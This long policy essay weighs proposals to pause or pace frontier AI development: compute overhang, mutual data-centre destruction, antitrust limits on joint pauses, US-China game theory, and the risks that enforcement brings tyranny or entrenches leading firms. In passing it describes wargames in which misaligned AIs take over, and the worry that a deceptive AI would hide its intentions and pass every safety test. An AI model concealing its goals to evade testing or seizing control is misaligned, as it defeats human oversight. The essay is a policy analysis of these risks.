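PauseAI responds to the overhang argument by proposing a pause with no fixed end date, lasting until there is broad agreement that developers can build frontier AI safely. The group also wants to pause the relevant hardware improvements. Chips accumulated during the pause wouldn't matter much if it ended only once safety was solved.

This works only if the pause ends as planned. A pause can collapse if governments change or one party walks out, as the Soviet Union did when it resumed nuclear testing in 1961. A very demanding condition for lifting the pause may make collapse more likely, because the pause has to last longer. It also adds to the fear that nobody would ever lift it.

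Carlsmith would prefer a series of decisions, and thinks it is a mistake to picture one long pause in which researchers solve the problem before racing resumes. Developers would have to meet a safety standard at each new level of ability before going on to the next, and restrictions would continue after each step up. Regulators could relax the standard if projects outside the agreement were catching up. Because the frontier would keep moving, less potential progress would build up behind the limit, and researchers could study each step.

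The AI Futures Project suggests some ways to run such a schedule. A government could begin by setting the share of compute that companies may use for capabilities research, then measure how fast models are improving and raise or lower the share accordingly. Later it could replace this limit with a limit on risk. Independent assessors would estimate the danger a company posed over the coming months, and the company could go faster if it had a strong safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that continuing is safe enough. Companies would try to look slower or safer than they were, so the schedule would depend on accurate measurements.

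Such a schedule can also fail by being too strict. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gave an example in a July 2026 interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. His team runs games in which people play governments, companies and AIs. In one, the governments limited the compute used for AI development without checking how companies used it, and cut it so far that alignment research made little progress over several years. Then a new US administration "let off the brakes", developers raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo thinks something like this happened about twice. A game is weak evidence about real governments, but this one shows how an overhang could combine with stalled safety research.

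### Destroying the chips if a deal fails

Kokotajlo's team knows that its main proposal would create a large overhang. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction, the US and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They open their AI research to each other and cap AI's abilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the two countries raise this cap together. They keep building data centres because the extra compute helps the economy and safety research. Companies publish new algorithms, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. If the deal broke down in the mid-2030s, anyone who ignored the rules would have far more chips than in 2030 and a public list of the most powerful forbidden techniques.

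The team's answer is mutually assured compute destruction. Each country would be able to destroy the data centres that the other had built since the deal, so that if the deal failed, both would go back to roughly the compute they had before it. Kokotajlo describes two ways to do this and would use both:

- **Kill switches.** American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and Chinese chips would need a code from the United States.
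- **Data centres abroad.** The United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. Either side could then seize or destroy the other's chips without attacking its home territory, which would make a wider war less likely.

Destroying a rival's chips would have extremely serious consequences, because each side would expect the other to retaliate. Kokotajlo wants the consequences to be serious enough that a country wouldn't wipe out its rival's data centres over a tariff, but would be willing to if the rival seemed about to build a superintelligence that could overpower everyone else. Governments would use ordinary diplomacy for anything less alarming.

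Davidson doubts that this would work. A country would have to notice its rival's violation very quickly, because with so many chips available, an intelligence explosion might take only days. It would have to destroy the chips before its rival defended them, disabled the kill switches, or copied its best model and methods elsewhere. With more than two powers, the location of data centres would also be a problem. If China could reach European data centres but America couldn't, America would have to trust China to destroy them.

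Kokotajlo's Plan A would make violations easier to detect by publishing records of the research in frontier data centres in real time, so that rival companies and foreign scientists could check them. Monthly visits by human inspectors would leave a company unwatched in between. But live records help only as long as cheaters can't fake them, and Davidson expects cheaters to use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses.

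Davidson is most worried that no country would give the order to punish a cheater, because the cheater would destroy that country's data centres in return. Nuclear deterrence works because the fear of retaliation stops each side from striking first, but here the same fear would discourage enforcement. A country would have to choose between certain economic ruin if it punished the cheater and the chance that everything would turn out fine if it didn't.

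The balance of chips would make it harder for China to agree to the mutual destruction of data centres. In the scenario, China has more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040. Both countries also keep their pre-deal share of chips in storage, so mutual destruction would leave China with about a tenth as much compute as the United States. The parties might also have to destroy each other's chip factories and robots, which could otherwise rebuild the data centres quickly and would by then make up most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips, and companies would fight much harder against this destruction.

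When the 80,000 Hours interviewer raised this problem, Kokotajlo agreed that it worried him. He imagined a US president who favoured fast AI development and believed that companies had found a safe path to superintelligence. Other countries might be unconvinced but not frightened enough to wreck their own economies. He argued that the risk would then probably be moderate, and the world would at least have had several slower years. But Kokotajlo calls bad decisions by regulators his team's "number one concern", and governments that underestimated the danger would leave the chips intact when destroying them mattered most.

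Davidson suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without a human decision. This would make the threat more believable, but it would also let AI systems start a military attack under a plan meant to keep people in control of AI. A false alarm could destroy much of the world economy.

### Limiting chips instead

Davidson's main alternative is to prevent the stockpile from forming. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal collapsed, everyone could start building again, but construction takes a long time, so there would be no large reserve to use immediately.

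Kokotajlo objects that a country can at least destroy a data centre, but nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also suspects that new methods cause more misalignment than larger versions of familiar ones, because new methods can break existing safety techniques. He also argues that extra compute makes it easier for developers to be careful. Today's models write out much of their reasoning in words that people can read. Future models might reason more efficiently in a form that people can't read, but developers with plenty of chips could keep using the safer, readable kind even if it needed ten times as much compute.

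Davidson accepts that scaling up with chips is probably safer for alignment, and isn't sure which approach is better overall. He also admits that software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. He would still start with software and limit chips, because governments can build more chips later but may never agree to give up those they already have. Kokotajlo's point about algorithms weakens this argument, since better software can't be taken back either. But it doesn't restore the case for relying on mutual destruction, which requires governments to wreck something their economies depend on.

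The AI Futures Project thinks destroying compute matters less for domestic limits, which it expects to gain about a year at most if other countries don't join. The longer an agreement lasts, the more unused chips build up. Kokotajlo said he would be "very happy" with a version of Plan A that banned new data centres and allowed more progress in algorithms.

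## Would careful developers and countries fall behind careless ones?

A large overhang builds up only if a slowdown holds back nearly everyone. If only some developers slow down, the others will close the gap and may take the lead. This could raise the risk, because the first dangerously capable system might come from whoever worried least about the danger, and careful developers with rivals close behind them would have less freedom to stop when they found a problem.

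### When one company slows down

Suppose a careful company is six months ahead of a careless one and stops for four months to work on safety. It is still two months ahead when it resumes. But if its next model needs another four months of safety work, the company must either use a model it distrusts or fall behind.

A company that is ahead can slow down until its lead is gone, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". The main advantage is that it doesn't need anyone else's agreement. The company could also keep going slowly after that, which Carlsmith calls dropping out of the race. It could then put more resources into safety research and share the results, but the companies still racing would create the dangers it had wanted to avoid.

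Anthropic has argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is", and that a slowdown might leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Nicholas Felstead, a lawyer who studies AI policy, quotes this argument in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). Felstead adds that each company may believe it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should stay ahead of them, though they can't all be right.

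A slowdown by most of the industry has a similar weakness. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, warn that if even one major developer refuses to take part, "we still face almost as much risk". This is about right if that developer is close to the frontier, but probably too pessimistic if it is far behind, since the others would have time before it caught up.

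Companies also have commercial reasons to keep going. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on the story investors tell about AI. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) observes that Silicon Valley's leaders often cite China as the reason they can't stop, although they seem to put the fiercest pressure on one another. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's Pachocki says that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously, though OpenAI is still racing.

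But a careful company may fall behind less than it fears, because racing causes delays too. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026. A more careful company might have avoided some of these setbacks.

### What companies may lawfully agree

The companies could agree to slow down together, but US antitrust law may forbid it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds of agreement "per se", without considering any justification. These include agreements to restrict output, and an agreement not to develop or release better models looks a lot like one.

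Felstead compares several ways to organise a pause and finds that the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves to one another:

| Arrangement | Legal risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | The others may carry on |
| Each company signs its own contract with a shared auditor, who tests models and triggers pauses | Intermediate | One company's failed test still holds back its competitors' products |
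| The companies sign a pausing agreement | High, because a court might condemn it per se | The companies could face years of litigation |
| A statute requires companies to stop at a set level of capability | Low, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy | Congress has to pass it |

The law therefore discourages the kinds of voluntary pause most likely to work. For a pause to hold, companies need to make firm commitments, tell each other when a model fails a test, check compliance and punish cheating. In court, these steps would help prove that the companies had made an agreement and what its terms were.

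Arguing that the agreement protects the public might not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from the companies. But a company's lawyers would have to advise it before any court had decided the point. If the company lost, it would owe three times the damage it had caused, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

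On 18 September, within three months of Felstead's article and six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions filed *Buist v. Anthropic* against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to improve their products more slowly. As Stan reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), their complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. It describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

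Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that asking for a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

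The companies could plausibly reply that agreeing in public that AI should advance more slowly is different from promising to slow down by a particular amount. Leicht and Singer noted that the industry hadn't settled on what "paced" development would mean. That vagueness may help the companies defend the plan in court, but it also makes the plan hard to carry out.

The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warns that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety.

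*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Law360) reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. The request has found little sympathy in Washington. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, gave his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want both new regulations and antitrust exemptions. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. The suspicion of "moat-digging," or protecting an established business from competitors, is reasonable because a joint slowdown would let the leading companies spend less on research without losing their places to one another.

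Felstead also opposes a general exemption. He suggests that the Justice Department and the FTC, which have opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors, could explain when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason. An earlier article in Lawfare proposed a legal safe harbour modelled on the exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Such a safe harbour would suit warnings about dangerous models better than a joint limit on research. A statute is the safest route to a limit that binds everyone, including companies that don't want to join.

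### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

A U.S. law can bind American companies but not China. Without a world government to force them, whether two countries would both slow down depends partly on what each gains by rushing.

Many commentators, including Axios, describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In the standard story, police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. So both confess, even though both would be better off if neither did.

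Carlsmith thinks the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each does best by making the same choice as the other, so if each trusts the other to hunt the stag, neither has a reason to chase a hare instead.

Carlsmith illustrates this with two countries that could build superintelligence. One country puts the risk of extinction at 50% if it builds first and 60% if its rival does. If neither rushes, the risk falls to 10%, and the world order ends up somewhere between the ones each country would have chosen.

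To compare the choices, count extinction as 0 and the country's preferred order as 1. Let *m* be the value of the shared order and *r* the value of an order run by the rival. Multiplying each by the chance of survival gives the following results:

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Country goes slowly** | 0.9*m* | 0.4*r* |
| **Country rushes** | 0.5 | Between 0.4*r* and 0.5 |

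If its rival goes slowly, a country should also slow down when 0.9*m* is greater than 0.5, or when *m* is above about 0.56. This means that it values sharing the future more than about 56% as much as getting its own way.

If the rival rushes, slowing down gives the country a payoff of 0.4*r*. Rushing gives it some chance of winning the race, which is worth 0.5, and otherwise leaves it with the same 0.4*r*. Rushing is therefore the better choice, because 0.5 is more than 0.4*r* even if the country likes its rival's order as much as its own.

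Suppose *r* is 0.4 and each country has an even chance of winning if both rush. Rushing together is worth 0.33, and going slowly while the rival rushes is worth 0.16. If *m* is 0.8, going slowly together is worth 0.72, more than the 0.5 from rushing alone, so the game is a stag hunt. If *m* is only 0.5, going slowly together is worth 0.45, which is better than rushing together but worse than rushing alone, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The same dangers can produce either game, depending on how much each country would dislike sharing power.

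Even in a stag hunt, a country needs some confidence that its rival will slow down too. With *m* at 0.8, slowing down is the better bet if the chance of that is above about 44%. With *m* at 0.6, the chance has to be above about 81%. Governments that can check what their rivals are doing could therefore accept a deal they would otherwise refuse. Carlsmith also warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because if each country assumes the other will race, both will.

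The outlook is worse if one side doesn't believe in the risk. A government that sees no danger of extinction values rushing against a slow rival at 1, which is better than *m*, so it rushes whatever the other country does. It may not even want a deal. With *m* at 0.8 and *r* at 0.4, it would prefer an open race to a mutual slowdown if it gave itself more than a two-thirds chance of winning. Even if the other government fully accepts the danger, its best response to a rival that will certainly rush is usually to rush too.

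A government could also accept that there is some risk and still rush. If it put the risk of building first at 20% instead of 50%, and the risk after a mutual slowdown at 10%, rushing against a slow rival would be worth 0.8, compared with 0.72 for slowing down too.

Slowing down makes sense even when the rival rushes if a second hurried project would add enough to the danger. It could, because the two projects might fail for different reasons. In the example above, if both rushing raised the total risk to 80%, joining the race would be worth 0.14 and staying out 0.16.

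The model treats the choice as final, but real governments can watch each other and change their decisions. It also assumes that a country that slows down loses its chance to be first, but a country with a large enough lead could slow down for a while and still be first even if its rival kept going.

### How large is the American lead?

The AI Futures Project estimates that the best American models are about four to eight months ahead of China's. The group thinks China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely.

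China would need longer than four to eight months because Chinese companies learn so much from American ones. They use algorithms discovered in the United States and distil American models, which means they cheaply copy part of a more capable model's ability by training their own models on its outputs. The two estimates imply that China would advance at between a third and two-thirds of its present speed if it had no new American work to copy.

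Gaining a year could be valuable. To show how a risk limit might work, the AI Futures Project imagines a rapid takeoff with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. In this example, pacing reduces the chance to around 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. The figures are only illustrative, but they show why the group supports a slowdown by one country. Such a slowdown has limits, though, because a 40% chance of takeover is still appalling. The group expects that an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

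If China seemed about to take the lead, the United States could speed up again. This would protect its position better than a fixed pause, but the government would have to know how close China was. If it overestimated its lead, it would speed up too late, and if it panicked at every new Chinese model, development would hardly slow at all.

### Nine times the compute

Parrack argues that the lasting American advantage is in computing power, where the United States leads China by about 9 to 1, and that a few months' lead in research is the wrong thing to measure. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of the world's AI compute and China 12%, a ratio of about 6.4 to 1. The two ratios may be based on different measures, but either would be a very large advantage.

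More compute allows a company to run more experiments at once and employ more AI researchers. It doesn't speed up research in proportion, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their AI is equally capable. The numbers fit a simple rule in which speed grows with the square root of compute:

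√3.5 ≈ 1.9

An American company could give up this advantage in speed and still keep pace. To match a Chinese competitor that used all its compute for research, it would need about 29% (1/3.5) of its own. If the competitor used half its compute for research, the American company would need about 14%. It could use the rest for customers, safety work and security. These shares hold even if the square-root rule is wrong, because both companies would be using the same amount of compute for research.

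The rule does affect how much the American company would slow down. Under it, the company could match the Chinese company while working substantially slower, at about 53% of the speed it could reach if it used the same share of its compute for research as its competitor.

A stricter limit on capabilities research would eventually make a careful developer fall behind. In an example from the AI Futures Project, an American company can use only 5% of its compute for this research, while its Chinese competitor uses half of its own. The American company would then have about a third as much research compute as its competitor and work about 59% as fast, so a six-month lead would last around 15 months. The group assumes that discoveries from safety research would be equivalent to another 5% of compute, which would extend the lead to about three years. This rough calculation leaves out copying and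 the possibility that AI will speed up its own development.

Parrack adds that even if Chinese models became just as good, its compute would still give the United States an advantage, because it could run about nine times as many models. These could work in the economy and the armed forces, and several could defend against each Chinese attacker. If China used half its compute for research and the United States used the same amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for everything else ((9 − 0.5)/0.5, counting China's total as 1).

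But this is an argument about national power, and Parrack takes the safety case for pacing as given. Nine American systems for every Chinese one might win an economic contest or hold off a cyberattack, but they would be much less reassuring if the Chinese system were misaligned, more capable than any of them and able to copy itself. Keeping pace with China also means speeding up whenever China does, so the slower country's speed limits how far the faster one can slow down.

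The advantage in chips may not last either. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that compute was the only important resource in which China meaningfully lagged. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that China will make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if the United States enforces its export controls poorly, and perhaps not until the late 2030s if it enforces them well. Parrack's argument is therefore stronger for a slowdown of a year or two than for one of ten years.

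### Copying and theft

A lead is useful only if the leader can keep it. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can distil American models, steal their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or copy the companies' secret methods. A thief who takes the weights gets the model without training it. Parrack cites 2024 RAND research that found frontier companies were not on course to protect themselves against a government.

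Chinese companies copy American models, which gives the United States a reason to slow down. When American companies improve their models more slowly, Chinese companies have less to copy, so China slows down too. Slowing down also gives the United States time to improve its security. If the United States raced to build superhuman AI first, China might steal the system almost as soon as it worked. The AI Futures Project thinks slowing research while hurrying to improve security could even leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most.

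Copying can also make a slowdown more harmful. If the best American model barely improves for a year, competitors have a year to distil or steal it, and those that were far behind may almost catch up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that a company that has caught up can then overtake the leader more easily. But it needs its own research to get ahead, since copying can only bring it level, and the country with more compute still has the advantage in research. Epoch AI adds that a new technique that helps both sides equally leaves a tenfold gap in compute unchanged.

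Some copying would continue under any policy. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that most advances in one country soon spread to the other or get stolen. According to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle*, Chinese researchers widely use American models through foreign intermediaries, although the American companies don't officially allow it. In one of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, the United States has kept its advantage in compute after tightening export controls and disrupting distillation.

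Whether copying strengthens the case for a slowdown therefore depends mostly on security. If companies use the time to protect their models, they may keep more of their lead than they would by racing. If they slow down but leave their models badly protected, they give up speed and lose their secrets anyway.

### Why each country distrusts the other

Some Americans doubt that China would keep an agreement. A July paper by the National Institute for Public Policy, NIPP (2026), argues that China has a long record of enjoying the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to prevent others from enforcing its obligations. American courts would enforce the same rules against American companies, so the agreement would mainly restrain the United States. However, cheating on trade makes a country richer, whereas cheating on AI safety could kill its own people, so China would have more reason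 to keep an AI agreement than a trade agreement if its leaders believed in that danger.

Leading Republicans don't think the United States should risk falling behind. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies to be accountable for what they create, but also thought it was important to stay ahead. Johnson's argument applies to a complete stop, but it is weaker against the pacing Parrack describes, in which American companies keep up with China and use the rest of their compute for other things.

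Chinese officials see Amodei's slowdown plan as an attempt to hold their country back. In his September essay, Amodei called for eventual coordination with China but also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry saw this as more evidence that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. The foreign ministry dismissed the warnings as "fearmongering".

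Xiang has a point, because chip controls help give the United States the lead it would use up by slowing down. To Beijing, a plan to slow down safely while keeping those controls looks like a plan to stay ahead. Anthropic argues that a strong American advantage would also make China more willing to discuss safety. That might happen if Chinese leaders decided they couldn't win the race, but they might instead try harder to make their own chips.

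Public statements are an unreliable guide to what governments believe, because governments also speak to gain an advantage. Judged by their statements alone, both countries would look like Carlsmith's player who doesn't accept the risk. Trump has called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy", and China's reaction to Amodei was more hostile than its actual position. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in May to hold talks on AI, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson then said the two leading AI powers needed to work together, as Zhu (2026) reports in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*. Tech Policy Press reports that China is moving to keep its most capable models closed and restrict who can use them. China already reviews models before release to control their content, and it could adapt that system to check their safety.

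Leicht and Singer think the Chinese government may change its mind if Chinese companies find evidence of catastrophic risks in their own models. The Hugging Face hack changed some Americans' minds. The Chinese government might change its mind without an accident in China if American companies shared enough of what they had learned, though that would mean giving technical information to a rival.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend that the two governments start by exchanging technical advice on dangers they share, such as cyberattacks and unreliable AI. They would leave export controls out of the talks, which would make it easier to begin. But an agreement to slow down would eventually have to deal with chips, because the size of the American lead and the limits of any slowdown both depend on them.

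## Could the power to slow AI be abused or become permanent?

An agreement about chips needs somebody to enforce it. Whoever can stop companies from building a technology as valuable as AI has a lot of power, and some opponents of a slowdown fear that power more than they fear AI. Others expect a slowdown to entrench a few companies, or to last long after it stops being useful.

### Would enforcement need a world government?

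Belrose doubts that governments could ever agree on a worldwide pause, and would oppose one even if they could. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose argues that the institutions needed to enforce such a pause would greatly increase the risk of "permanent global tyranny", and counts that as an existential catastrophe in its own right.

Any country in a pause could become richer and stronger by secretly breaking it, so whoever enforced the pause would have to be powerful enough to deter every country from cheating. The enforcer would need inspectors who could enter any building and enough force to stop a country that refused to join. Officials could use those powers against their critics, and no government would be strong enough to restrain them.

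In an exchange about the essay, Belrose put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30–40% if a global pause worked, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from failed alignment at only 1–2%. A simple test shows how much depends on these guesses. Let *p* be the risk from AI, *f* the share of it that a pause would remove, *t* the chance of tyranny and *w* how bad tyranny is compared with extinction. Leaving other effects aside, a pause is worth having if

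*p* × *f* > *t* × *w*

If the risk of extinction from AI (*p*) is 2% and the chance of tyranny from a pause (*t*) is 30%, a pause that removed all the AI risk would be worthwhile only if extinction were more than 15 times as bad as tyranny. For someone who puts the AI risk at 20% and expects a pause to halve it, extinction would have to be more than three times as bad. If the chance of tyranny were only 2%, that person would favour the pause even if the two were equally bad.

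A critic in the same exchange thought Belrose's fear of tyranny was exaggerated. People could have raised the same fear about controlling nuclear weapons, but treaties and inspections have mostly contained those weapons without a world government.

The comparison works well at first. Making a bomb takes rare materials and large plants, and training a frontier model takes chips that, as Carlsmith points out, depend on a few suppliers such as ASML and TSMC. But better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs. Suppose inspectors start by watching every cluster of 100,000 chips or more. To keep covering anyone who could train an equally capable model, they would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters:

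| Time since the pause began | Chips needed, if the number halves every 8 months | Chips needed, if it halves every 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 12,500 | 35,000 |
| 5 years | 550 | 7,400 |
| 10 years | 3 | 550 |

Carlsmith cites eight months as the recent rate, but he expects progress to slow during a pause because researchers would have less compute for experiments. Capable models may never fit on three chips. On the other hand, the table leaves out improvements in the chips themselves. Inspectors could concentrate on large data centres for the first couple of years, but after ten years they might have to watch small businesses and university departments.

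Watching for new algorithms would be even more intrusive, because people can work on them almost anywhere. Carlsmith says the surveillance needed to establish with high confidence that nobody was working on them would be "extremely scary in itself". Bostrom once imagined an extreme version, in which everybody wears a collar with cameras and microphones and officers watch the footage for signs of forbidden work.

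The nuclear comparison is a good answer for a slowdown of a few years but a poor one for a ban lasting decades. Belrose's 30–40% estimate looks much too high for the year or two that Amodei wants, but it is harder to dismiss for a ban that has to last until researchers have raised a generation of more intelligent humans.

### Why a temporary pause might not end

Matthew Barnett, whom Belrose cites on the danger of tyranny, thinks a short pause could easily turn into a long one. In 2023, he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date.

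A pause could become permanent if the law required developers to prove their systems safe before resuming. The AI that people worry about most would hide its intentions and might pass every test that an honest AI would pass. Barnett therefore expected no proof within six months and doubted there would be one within decades. As an overhang built up, lifting the pause would look more dangerous each year, and regulators would keep extending it. People who want to stop AI for other reasons, such as protecting jobs, would support the extensions. Barnett points to Germany, where a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident in 2011 became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant.

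If a law pausing AI development lapsed after a year, supporters would need a new vote to keep the pause, instead of opponents needing one to end it. This wouldn't guarantee an end to the pause, since legislators can renew a law out of habit, but they would have to look at it again.

But if the law has an expiry date, everyone knows when the race will resume. Developers can stockpile data and plan their training runs for the day after, and a rival country can wait. They have less to gain from waiting if the limit loosens in stages when the law lapses, although somebody still has to enforce the stages.

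Governments could also agree in advance on what developers must show before they resume, and require something less than proof. The AI Futures Project notes that American aviation rules allow up to a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Regulators can use that number because engineers have decades of experience with aircraft. Nobody has comparable experience with superintelligence, and cautious assessors could make a numerical standard as hard to meet as a proof. Agreeing early would still help, because a test is easier to agree on before people take sides over the result. Belrose predicts that the decision to lift a pause would become a culture-war issue, "almost totally divorced from the actual state of safety research".

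Some of the difficulty of ending a pause comes from treating safety as a fixed endpoint. AI Frontiers' *We’re Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* accepts working backwards from a desired end state as a way to think about strategy, but warns against fixating on a single outcome chosen in advance. If a pause can end only when somebody has solved alignment, one unsolved problem is enough to keep it going. Developers could meet a more modest standard for the next model much sooner.

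Carlsmith thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, but he thinks humanity won't have that option because any restraint will have too many gaps. This answers part of Barnett's worry, since a pause that nobody can enforce for decades won't be permanent. But a pause could still last indefinitely in the countries that obey it while others keep developing AI, which would be worse than a permanent worldwide pause or a short one.

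Some people would not regard a permanent pause as a failure. If they believe that people at our present level of intelligence can't build superintelligence safely, they would think it correct to set a standard for ending the pause that no one can meet. But a government that wants an indefinite ban should propose one openly. If it promises a six-month pause and then keeps extending it, people will have good reason to distrust its next promise.

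### Fewer hands on the technology

Carlsmith's greatest concern about restraint is that it might concentrate power, but he worries less about regulation within one country. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and many companies can still make them. An AI regulator could work the same way. Each company would submit its safety case, and the regulator would approve or reject the next step. Neither the regulator nor the other companies would get control of the model.

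A neutral regulator is much harder to find for rival countries. An international body might need to see an American project's most valuable technical secrets to judge whether the project is safe. If some of the body's staff came from China, or might be working for China, American officials would assume that the secrets would leak, and any secret Chinese project could then use them. Chinese officials would have the same fear about staff with ties to the United States.

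The countries could share everything, perhaps by merging their work into one joint project. Or one country could become strong enough to impose limits on the rest without sharing its own work. Either way, far fewer people would control the most capable AI. Carlsmith is especially worried about plans in which one country or alliance, even a democratic one, uses AI-powered military dominance to enforce restraint.

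A slowdown can have the same effect on a smaller scale if the rules cover only what companies release. In a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier*, Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned that such rules would push the most advanced abilities into private or specialised systems that outsiders couldn't examine and only a few people could use. He wrote that they might "slow access without slowing the frontier". To avoid this, the AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it to build the next one.

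Governments might also exempt themselves. A reader of Katja Grace's *AI pause the case for ASAP* (2026) imagined an actual pause, as opposed to an ideal one, with an exemption that gave the National Security Agency the most advanced AI. Such an exemption seems quite likely to me if security officials are involved in making the law, and it would leave the strongest systems with people who are used to working in secret.

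But racing can concentrate power too. If AI speeds up its own development, one company or government could pull so far ahead that nobody could restrain it. A slowdown would give courts, legislatures and other countries time to prepare. Carlsmith adds that even governments that don't believe in misalignment would have a reason to join a slowdown, because they wouldn't want a rival to gain military supremacy. A slowdown's effect on the concentration of power depends on whether it leaves several developers in place or merges them into one project.

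Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, an AI company, signed the July statement even though he thinks many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI "into a few hands". He signed because he expects a mechanism invented during a crisis to be a bad one. A frightened government would probably choose whatever it could set up fastest, and taking over the leading project might look simpler than building a regulator.

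### Would the leading companies write the rules?

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, describe regulatory capture as industry co-opting regulation to put private interests ahead of public welfare. They accept that companies have a legitimate role in making policy. The leading AI companies are accused of wanting rules that would protect them from competitors.

In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reports the worry that a slowdown would consolidate the power of the largest companies just as many others were trying to catch up. The venture capital firm a16z, which has its own investments to protect, claims that the "true purpose" of AI regulation is to suppress open-source work and deter start-ups. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption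 "a ruse".

The South Korean journalist 정 (2026) explains in *'개발 속도 조절' 주장하지만 속셈은 복잡한 美 AI기업들* that companies that raced less could spend less on training while still earning revenue from the models they had already released. That would be especially useful to a company preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic was. The article also reports that the White House adviser David Sacks rejected the idea that the companies' motive was altruistic, and said that companies that believed superintelligence was dangerous could agree among themselves not to build it. A few days later, customers sued four companies over a similar kind of agreement.

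A profitable policy can still be a good one, so the motive doesn't settle much. The details of the rule matter more. Suppose a leader has a million chips and a challenger has 100,000:

| Rule | Leader's research chips | Challenger's research chips |
|---|---|---|
| At most 30% of a company's chips for research | 300,000 | 30,000 |
| At most 50,000 chips for research | 50,000 | 50,000 |

The leader keeps its tenfold advantage under the percentage limit but loses it under the fixed limit. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use 70% of their chips for outside customers, which could be even harder on a start-up with no product. The start-up would have to leave most of its chips idle unless it could rent them out.

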